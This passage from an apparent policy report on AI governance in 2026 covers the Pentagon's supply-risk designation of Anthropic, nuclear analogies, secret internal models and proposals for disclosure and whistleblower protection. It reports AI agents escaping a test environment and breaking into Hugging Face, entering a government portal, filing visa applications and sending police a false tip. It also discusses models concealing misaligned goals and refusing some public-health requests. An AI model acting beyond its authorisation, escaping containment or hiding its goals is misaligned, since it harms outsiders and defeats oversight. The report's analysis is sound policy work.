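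The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different laws, but the judges saw the same facts very differently. Lin recorded that the researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly dealt with the problem. She also found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

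The majority's worry is still real, because tests can miss things. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the same is true of every frontier model, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Excluding one supplier did not help the Pentagon understand the others' models. If opacity was the problem, it could have required all its suppliers to hand over their evidence of how their models behave.

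On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In Lawfare, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two restrictions in Lin's account.

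The dispute may affect how much developers choose to tell the public, although none of these legal claims was about informing it. Michael's memorandum justified the designation partly on the grounds that Anthropic had been acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Other developers will have noticed that a company's public warnings can be used against it in court. Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar concern about safeguards, telling the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic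 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The biologists who announced a voluntary pause in the 1970s faced a milder version of this trouble in Cambridge. Requiring every developer to disclose would give some protection.

The lawsuit itself led to disclosures. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued, and the public can now read passages from Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei because Lin quoted them.

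### A company with the power of a state

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked in *Anthropic and Alignment* what would follow if Amodei meant literally his remark that selling AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He reasoned that nuclear weapons restrict even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes as powerful, he argued, a company that builds it and sets conditions on its use is building a rival to the American military, and no state would tolerate that. He concluded that Anthropic must leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President; otherwise, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

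Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, reached much the same conclusion by considering what a state is. A government can't enforce its laws if a private army could defeat it. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he wrote that this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect their models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb. If they are right, a company that insists on full control of such a model is in effect asking for the right to own a nuclear bomb.

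Both arguments are conditional. Thompson says today's models obviously do not rival the American military, and Smith expects a state to seize frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Neither condition had been met in February 2026, so neither argument could justify the designation, which Thompson himself called extreme. Thompson also thinks the world would be safer if developers published their models for anyone to use, a view hardly anyone holds about bomb designs. He seems to be holding Amodei to a comparison he doesn't fully accept.

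Rob Wiblin (2026), who presents the *80,000 Hours* podcast, objected that Thompson predicts coercion and then treats the prediction as an excuse for it. A shopkeeper may know that a gang will burn down his shop unless he pays, but he does not owe the gang any money. Wiblin also doubted that officials shared Thompson's reasoning. He argued that if they had believed companies were building the equivalent of private nuclear weapons, they would have worried about the whole industry, proposed legislation and tried to keep the designs from China. Instead, they punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors. Five months later, Lin's findings about the officials' motives supported Wiblin's doubt.

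Patel, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic, conceded more to Thompson. He agreed that if only one company could make nuclear weapons, no government would accept its veto over their use. But the Pentagon could turn to about half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. Patel expects many more companies to match the best models of early 2026 within a year.

This is a good reply as long as it stays true. Patel says he would change his mind if one company pulled so far ahead that it might take over the world. But outsiders would struggle to tell when that had happened, because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. Anyone who relies on competition to keep AI companies in check therefore needs them to report what their best models can do.

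### The company that sells the bomb with conditions

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026), who works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, turned the analogy into a story. He asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, with a bloody invasion of Japan about to begin. In the story, Truman gets a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer, who runs a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, that has just tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready.

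In Torenberg's hypothetical, Truman wants to buy atomic bombs from Oppenheimer's company. Oppenheimer says the company will demonstrate a bomb to Japanese observers somewhere uninhabited, but it won't allow "all lawful military uses". Any bomb it supplies will have a switch that disarms it near a city. The company will keep its own bombs and can turn the switch off on those. Torenberg asks what Truman should do, and says that if Amodei is right about AI, America is already in this position.

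Most readers will feel that Truman can't accept this situation, partly because of details that don't match Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. McBombalds is the only seller, and its switch works without Truman's consent. Anthropic had competitors, and it had only a contract clause, not a switch. The demonstration McBombalds proposes is also not outlandish, since the Franck Report asked for much the same thing in June 1945.

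Oddly, the President in the story first hears of the bomb from a sales call. By then the company has already run a test that, according to its own memorandum, had some chance of igniting the atmosphere. Torenberg mentions the memorandum only in passing, as a sign of how much the company likes to worry. Yet a reader could agree with Oppenheimer about bombing cities and still think he should have sent Truman the memorandum before the test. A duty to warn the government is easier to defend than a duty to sell it the bomb, because it does not depend on whether the government would use the bomb well.

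Torenberg says anyone who would keep such a weapon from the government must explain who deserves it more. Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons for the Pentagon, thinks voters have already answered that question. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He pointed out that words like "autonomous" and "defensive" have no agreed meaning. A system that protects an aircraft carrier off the coast of a hostile country, for example, may or may not count as defensive. A company that writes such words into a contract gets a say in deciding what they mean.

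Some evidence suggests that this could have become a practical problem. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would not want to have to phone for permission. Patel said that as Defense Secretary he would probably have turned down the contract. He would also refuse a deal that let Elon Musk withdraw his Starlink satellite service from a war Musk thought Congress had not authorised.

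Turning down a contract fully solves Luckey's problem, though, without any punishment. A company that refuses to supply its product for some purpose doesn't decide whether the Pentagon pursues that purpose, because the Pentagon could still use someone else's model. Wiblin adds that being able to refuse the government is part of what distinguishes a democracy from China or North Korea. He also cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it wants. The poll suggests the restrictions were popular, but public support doesn't determine who has the authority to impose them.

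Luckey appeals to elections without mentioning that voters can hold their leaders responsible for using AI in war or surveillance only if they find out about it. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier cannot see what the military does with the model, and much of the work is classified. In 1944 the elected government had undisputed control of the bomb project, yet hardly anyone in Congress knew about it.

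### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Other objections to the analogy concern the technology itself. The six differences raised most often do not all count against the same conclusion.

| How AI differs | Effect on the case for control | Effect on the case for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model contains no scarce material that inspectors can trace | Weaker | Stronger, but reports are harder to check |
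| It is useful throughout the economy | Weaker | Little change |
| Private companies paid for it | Weaker | Stronger |
| The public can already use it | Weaker for a state monopoly | Somewhat weaker for released models |
| Anyone with the weights can copy it quickly | Weaker after release, stronger before | Stronger for warnings, weaker for technical details |
| It has not yet caused a catastrophe | Weaker | Somewhat weaker |

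Inspectors can check a reported stock of uranium by weighing it. They can also trace the chips and electricity that a developer needs for training, as Belfield proposes, but the finished model is a computer file, so there is no physical stock to compare with the developer's report. Officials who cannot find a dangerous model themselves have to rely on its developer to tell them about it, and they would struggle to detect a false report. The usual remedy is to place someone inside the company.

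Patel emphasises the second difference most. He writes that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed everything from farming to war. By Thompson's logic, a nineteenth-century government could have seized any factory it liked. Patel would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and leave the technology in private hands.

His history is incomplete, since industrialisation also produced nuclear technology, and in 1946 Congress took over that entire field, including electricity generation. But almost nobody outside the government was using fission then, whereas seizing frontier AI in 2026 would affect businesses in every industry. It would also be harder to seize only the dangerous part, because bomb-grade uranium is physically different from ordinary reactor fuel, while the same model weights can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.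 Safeguards against the poisoner can also obstruct the researcher, which may be why Claude refused some requests from a public health agency.

A report about a danger, by contrast, takes nothing away from the people who use the model, so someone can reject the nuclear comparison and still want more information. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes this position. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and opposes restricting powerful models to a few approved holders, but it also calls for governments to gather much better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

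In 1946, Congress was mostly taking control of things the government had already paid for. Anthropic raised its own money, including $81.3 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A government that wanted to own Claude would have to take it from Anthropic's shareholders. It would also know little about the research at first, because it did not commission the work and has no right to the results unless a law or contract provides one.

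Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, public release most weakens the case for disclosure. Nobody outside the government could examine an atomic bomb in 1946, but anyone can subscribe to Claude, and independent researchers test released models and publish what they find. To that extent, the public can learn about the models without the developer's help. However, the researchers cannot see the company's own records, a version without safeguards, or a model still in development.

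Smith finds public release alarming for another reason. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round a model's safeguards and tells it to design a lethal virus and find a laboratory to make it. He thinks the state is letting the whole population own a weapon. If he is right, the remedy would look like the rules for guns or cars, with licences and monitoring for users, a form of control quite unlike the one Congress imposed on the bomb.

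Timing matters because model weights are easy to copy. A government can stop the sale of a model whose weights are still on the company's computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Its power over a release is therefore much more useful beforehand, which is the main argument for reviewing models before release. Warnings are also more useful then. But technical details spread as easily as weights, which weakens the case for publishing those details.

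Finally, when Congress passed the 1946 Act, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas AI has not caused a comparable catastrophe. Smith thinks this is the real reason governments don't regulate AI as a weapon, and he compares AI to airliners before 11 September 2001. He may well be right about the politics, but the lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the danger is smaller or further off than AI companies say.

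That uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid control than to avoid disclosure. A government that seized or ruined a company because of a mistaken forecast could not easily undo it, while unnecessary reporting requirements would waste some money and staff time. Cambridge's reporting rules, for example, did not drive its biotechnology companies away.

### Public ownership

The most drastic conclusion anyone draws from the analogy is that the state should own frontier AI, as it owned fissionable material after 1946. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought in 2024 that the American government would never let a start-up build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In a passage Patel quotes, Aschenbrenner compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. During the 2026 dispute, Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, warned that an industry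 which took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalised.

The United States has not tried to nationalize Anthropic. Its threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have compelled the company to supply a service but left its owners in place. The government can also exert control without ownership through export controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed them on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them 18 days later, according to Harris and Cho.

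Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy and whom Smith quotes at length, saw the February threats as an attack on private property. Ball agreed that the military should probably not accept a supplier's policy restrictions, but he thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and explained why. In his view, the Pentagon went much further by threatening to ruin the company, and in doing so told every American business that it could keep its property only until the government wanted it for national security.

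Smith answered that the issue was the state's monopoly on force, not property. But Ball was writing about a contract for an existing product, while Smith was writing about a weapon that might exist later. A person could agree with Ball about Claude in 2026 and with Smith about some future model. That person would then need a way to tell when the product had become a weapon, and the developer would have most of the evidence.

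Patel's objection is more general. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust such a technology to private companies, but sees no reason to think that the Pentagon or the White House would look after it better. He is also wary of regulation, because officials could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk". They might call a model manipulative for criticising the administration's tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to spy on citizens. This is a strong argument against any law that lets officials block a model on such grounds, but a weaker one against a duty to report, which leaves the model on sale. Officials could still use a vague reporting duty to harass a company they disliked, so a disclosure law is safer if it lists exactly what a developer must report.

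The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for a different kind of public ownership. In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, he wrote that corporations will build AI that appears to serve its users but serves the corporations' own interests. He wants public models, answerable to voters and open about how they were made, as a counterweight to corporate ones. He bases his argument on what private AI may do to its users, not on a comparison with nuclear weapons, and he would let companies continue developing their own models.

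The two proposals would have nearly opposite effects on what the public knows. Schneier's proposal requires models to be open. A state monopoly modeled on the one created in 1946 would probably be secret, like the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, so the public would lose the test results that companies now publish and would not hear some disputes over how AI is used. Amodei could publish his reasons for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and he could sue when the government retaliated. A state laboratory director who objected to a secret use of AI would be in a position closer to Szilárd's in 1945, when he asked officials he disagreed with to pass on his letter.

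## AI systems used only inside companies: the case for and against disclosure

A state monopoly would probably hide frontier AI from the public, but a private company can also hide a model by not releasing it. The company's staff can still use the model, and one obvious use is to help build the next model.

Developers of a new AI model have to write a lot of code and design, run and interpret many experiments. A model that does some of this work speeds up the development of its successor, which can then do more of it. Researchers call the complete version of this loop, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help, recursive self-improvement. People who judge a company by its released products will notice the loop late.

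AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, an early stage of recursive self-improvement. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published an assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted some material on that point. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But METR's confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the low end would be a much less dramatic change.

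Claude's ordinary users could not have worked any of this out. Public benchmarks show what a model can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### How long models stay inside

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the public typically hears about a frontier capability roughly three to nine months after it first exists. He called this a guess and gave no data. Companies seldom publish when they first noticed a capability, so outsiders can usually calculate only the minimum length of the gap.

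Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP. Astra was therefore used only inside the company for 27 days after the August statement, plus however long staff had been using it before then. The Next Web reported that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, which the company had already used for a result announced in September.

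Some models may never be released. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A disclosure duty that begins at release would never apply to a model that stayed unreleased, however much the company used it.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He argued against hidden development in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, a higher standard than most definitions set.

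He first argues that the leaders of a company that had built AGI would keep quiet for months while the system automated their research. They would expect a public backlash if they announced it, and they would worry about competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also worry about the government shutting them down. They would need fewer people than earlier secret projects did, so there would be fewer people who could leak.

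A few dozen employees would then have to work out whether the newest system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the wartime physicists who had to decide whether a bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. He expects the arguments about AI to involve "fewer calculations and more speculation".

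William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, thinks that people who have put years into building a system and making it safe can't be relied on to think critically about how it might go wrong. He ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer for a system's safety, from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and places a safety argument that no independent person has examined second from the bottom.

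The number of reviewers matters so much to Kokotajlo because a system that has acquired the wrong goals might try to keep its developers from noticing. Systems don't hide most faults, and developers can fix those once they find them. But if a system with the wrong goals is more capable than its developers and has wide access to the company's computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few faults of this kind. He bases this on judgement rather than measurement. A footnote gives his probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to only 95 percent and include two categories that he never defines.

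Even if the system is trustworthy, the few people who control it would have more power than anyone has had before, and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller, more plausible temptation, in which leaders who fear a trial for earlier reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid one.

He does not think telling the White House would help much. A company with bad intentions would want to tell the President early, because a President who already shared the secret would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. The President would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, and would hesitate to bring in many experts because they might leak.

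Finally, Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy would work against foreign rivals. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, just as Soviet intelligence learned about the bomb project while most of Congress knew nothing. One reader of his essay pointed out that some of the wartime spies wanted to prevent any single country from dictating to the rest, which informing Congress would not have achieved. So the pattern of leaks in the 1940s depended partly on the spies' politics and may not repeat.

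By late 2026 the prediction about motives looked too simple. Anthropic had given METR enough access to assess its research, and OpenAI had announced a dangerous capability before releasing the model. Neither company behaved as if it wanted to hide everything. But both could decide what to reveal and when, and neither had yet built anything that meets Kokotajlo's definition of AGI. Their reasons for secrecy would be much stronger once they had. His point about review does not depend on the prediction, because a few people checking a dangerous system are likely to miss more than a large and varied group would, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

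### The disclosures he proposes

Kokotajlo first published a list of remedies in *Time* magazine in October 2024, with Dean Ball, the future White House adviser. The two disagreed about regulation. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September, and Ball had opposed it. They agreed on four things:

1. A company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, even if the model is still in development.
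2. It should publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
3. It should publish its safety cases and its assessment of the risks, so that outsiders can discuss them.
4. Whistleblowers should have legal protection.

The first proposal deals most directly with hidden models, because the reporting duty begins when the company observes the capability. American reactor operators follow a similar rule, with deadlines that run from an event or its discovery. But they do not write the list of reportable events. An AI company that defines "major" capabilities in its own safety plan could define them so narrowly that it rarely had anything to report.

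In his later essay Kokotajlo asked for more. He wanted chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and then regulation would make the promise hard to break:

- Once its systems reached a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get access, under heavy monitoring, to every model the company was still using internally.
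- The company would publish a safety case explaining why it did not think it was endangering the public, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could post their own opinions of the safety case, including critical ones, without the company's approval.

The company would keep the model weights to itself. Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking safety. Ten thousand researchers would be a few hundred times as many as the few dozen insiders he imagines, though the researchers would have less time and know less about how the company trained the model. Outsiders would have the information and a chance to object, but he admits that the same small group would still make the decisions.

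His recommendations have some support from people with less dramatic expectations. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends 23 measures. The first is for companies to publish information about trends and risks in automating their research. The second is for Congress to legislate for transparency about how companies manage those risks, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protection and published specifications of how models should behave.

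### Rivals, attackers and trade secrets

Readers who debated the essay disagreed mainly about how much its remedies would help a company's competitors. One accepted that China might find out anyway, but doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Published scores would show rivals which lines of research were working and help them raise money. Access to the models would let competitors train their own systems on the models' answers, a technique called distillation.

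Another reader replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its effect on all of them. Helping the laggards is bad for safety only if the leader would have used a bigger lead to do more safety work. The second reader also thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. The public hears the same rumours but has no credible source, so it can dismiss them as hype. The first reader partly agreed, saying that transparency would probably raise spending on safety, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce it at between 2 and 20 percent.

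Much depends on how far disclosure would speed up lagging developers, which remains unsettled. A capability score alone reveals little about how a model was built. Letting ten thousand people use an unreleased model would reveal much more, so a legislature worried about distillation (training another model on its outputs) could reasonably require companies to publish the scores and restrict access to the model.

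A related worry is that announcements make everyone race harder. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so an announcement couldn't make matters much worse.

That assumption became less secure in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit how powerful their models become until researchers can monitor them better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Altman endorsed the idea. Companies that can slow down together could also speed up again if one of them announced a breakthrough. But such an agreement would itself require disclosure, because no company could otherwise tell whether the others were keeping their unreleased models within the limits.

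*Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes this reasoning to its extreme. It proposes an arms control deal under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes its central mechanism. Everyone can see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and either country can ask for a ban on whatever alarms it. This would give a company's methods to all its competitors. Such openness makes sense only if the deal also stops them from using those methods to race ahead, so it is not a model for a disclosure law in one country.

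Kokotajlo concedes that his remedies would let dangerous people learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate the harm, because the main foreign adversaries will already know. That argument is reasonable for governments with intelligence services, but it is weak for a small group that wants to make a pathogen. Against such a group, his plan relies on keeping the weights private and monitoring the researchers.

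The same two readers argued about whether monitoring would be enough. The sceptic noted that companies did not give even academics versions of their models without safeguards. The other suggested using automatic filters like those already on companies' public products, and thought that ten thousand people with limited access could do little harm, except perhaps in biology. The sceptic answered that it is hard to tell whether somebody using a model without safeguards means harm, but agreed that monitoring could work well if each researcher had a small allowance and people read about one transcript in a thousand. By the end they were mostly discussing how to run the scheme, not whether it was possible.

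Disclosure could also expose trade secrets, because a full record of how a company uses AI in its research would show how it does that research. A safety case can usually describe results and leave out training methods. When those methods can't be left out, a law could handle trade secrets as the chemical right-to-know law of 1986 does.

A more fundamental objection than leaks, raised by one reader, is that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals holds the power, however many people are watching, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. Publication would not change that, but it could warn legislators and courts while they could still intervene, if they were willing to.

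### Reporting the use of AI to build AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants developers to report regularly on how far they have automated their own research. It set out a detailed scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026, followed by a framework in October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described the October framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

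The August scheme would apply to any company that had begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its timetable is modeled on securities laws, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events. A developer would file a report on research automation every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

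ARI wants the reports to rest on numbers that an inspector can check. One is the share of the company's computing power used by AI systems working on their own in each area of research. Another is the share of those systems' output that a human examines. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement these numbers.

The reports would also have to show whether human oversight was real. A supervisor cannot oversee more output than a person can read. ARI's test is whether the volume and speed of the output allow a person to assess each distinct action, and whether people can and do step in before the results enter the company's wider work.

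Most of this information would go only to the government. The filings would be confidential, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets. The public would get summaries of one category (safety, evaluation and oversight) and an annual aggregate report. An aggregate of only a handful of companies could easily hide the one that was furthest ahead.

ARI would keep the other categories confidential because it considers them more commercially sensitive and less useful to the public. That is sensible if the agency that receives the filings is competent and independent. But Kokotajlo fears that executives and officials will keep the secret together, and a confidential filing to the executive branch would not prevent that. A duty to share the filings with a congressional committee, like the one that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, would address part of his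 objection without making anything public.

Any such scheme would also need a use for the information. In proposals published on 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested risk assessments before companies deploy advanced models internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Notice at the start of a three-month wait would give officials time to examine the model, whereas notice four days after a sudden acceleration may come too late to affect anything.

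The federal government had not adopted either idea by the end of November. Jay Clayton, the head of President Trump's AI task force, said in October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a plan for reporting incidents, and research automation can proceed for months without one.

Anthropic has published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. No law required Anthropic to publish this, and few companies voluntarily publish figures that might alarm people.

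Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading, so Claude helped to judge its own role. If the models overrate AI's contribution or miss what the human researchers added, every monthly figure could be wrong in the same direction. A new rating model might also judge the same work differently from the old one, and outsiders could mistake the difference for a change in the research. Anthropic could test for both errors by having independent researchers rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

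Asking employees instead does not solve the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

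ARI prefers computing logs and review rates, which avoid both kinds of self-assessment. But the share of computing power an AI system uses doesn't measure how important its work is. The system could use half of a company's chips on routine tests, or very few of them on an idea that makes the next model possible.

### What employees can tell outsiders

Employees are the people best placed to contradict a company's account of a model used only internally. In 2024 Saunders described how OpenAI had discouraged its employees from doing so. It asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and refused to negotiate. It began to withdraw the terms only after they became public.

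OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group to advise the chief executive on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Saunders concluded that the company could have fired a member who disagreed, then used that person's equity to get them to sign an agreement not to tell the public or the government.

Saunders's own essay contains the kind of information such agreements can suppress. He recounts that the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk, and that a senior executive suggested there might be reasons to. After Saunders and several colleagues objected, OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model. The published framework included that commitment but not the earlier omission or the disagreement over it.

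In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, among them all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

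- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away equity.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

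The last of these is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides whether the other channels have failed and may misjudge it. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The anonymous channel would make such releases less likely, provided someone competent handled the reports.

Employees still speak out without such protection, but they are limited in what they can say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The public learns something important about his colleagues' opinions from this statement, but a regulator still would not know which model to examine or what to look for.

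The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it safer to give a regulator those details. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. It would protect workers who report violations of federal law to federal officials, Congress or their own managers. It would also protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, which addresses the letter's complaint about risks that break no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers can, and could not waive that right in an employment contract. The bill would not protect workers who went to a newspaper, so it would mainly improve what the government knows.

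It does not appear to have become law. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. A broader draft that Obernolte released in June with Representative Lori Trahan would also have established whistleblower protections, but it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. California already has a whistleblower clause. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

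## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026: who was told, and when

The public has sources besides whistleblowers for news about models that companies use internally. In 2026 several models running as agents did things to outsiders that their developers had not asked for, and the developers then had to decide whom to tell. Agents work through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.

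These are the main cases. A blank cell means that no date is established.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Victim or government told | Public told | From event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 |
| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Prime Minister | 97 days |
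| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Incident disclosed by Meta | | | | 5 August | |
| Events confirmed by Google | May | | | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Anthropic model filed visa applications | May and August | | | October | 4 to 5 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | 2 to 3 months |

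### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, and copied credentials and some private data.

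Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to some stolen Hugging Face credentials, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that it was responsible for the attack, when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. It told the public on 21 July.

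One day from discovery to announcement is fast, but OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates:

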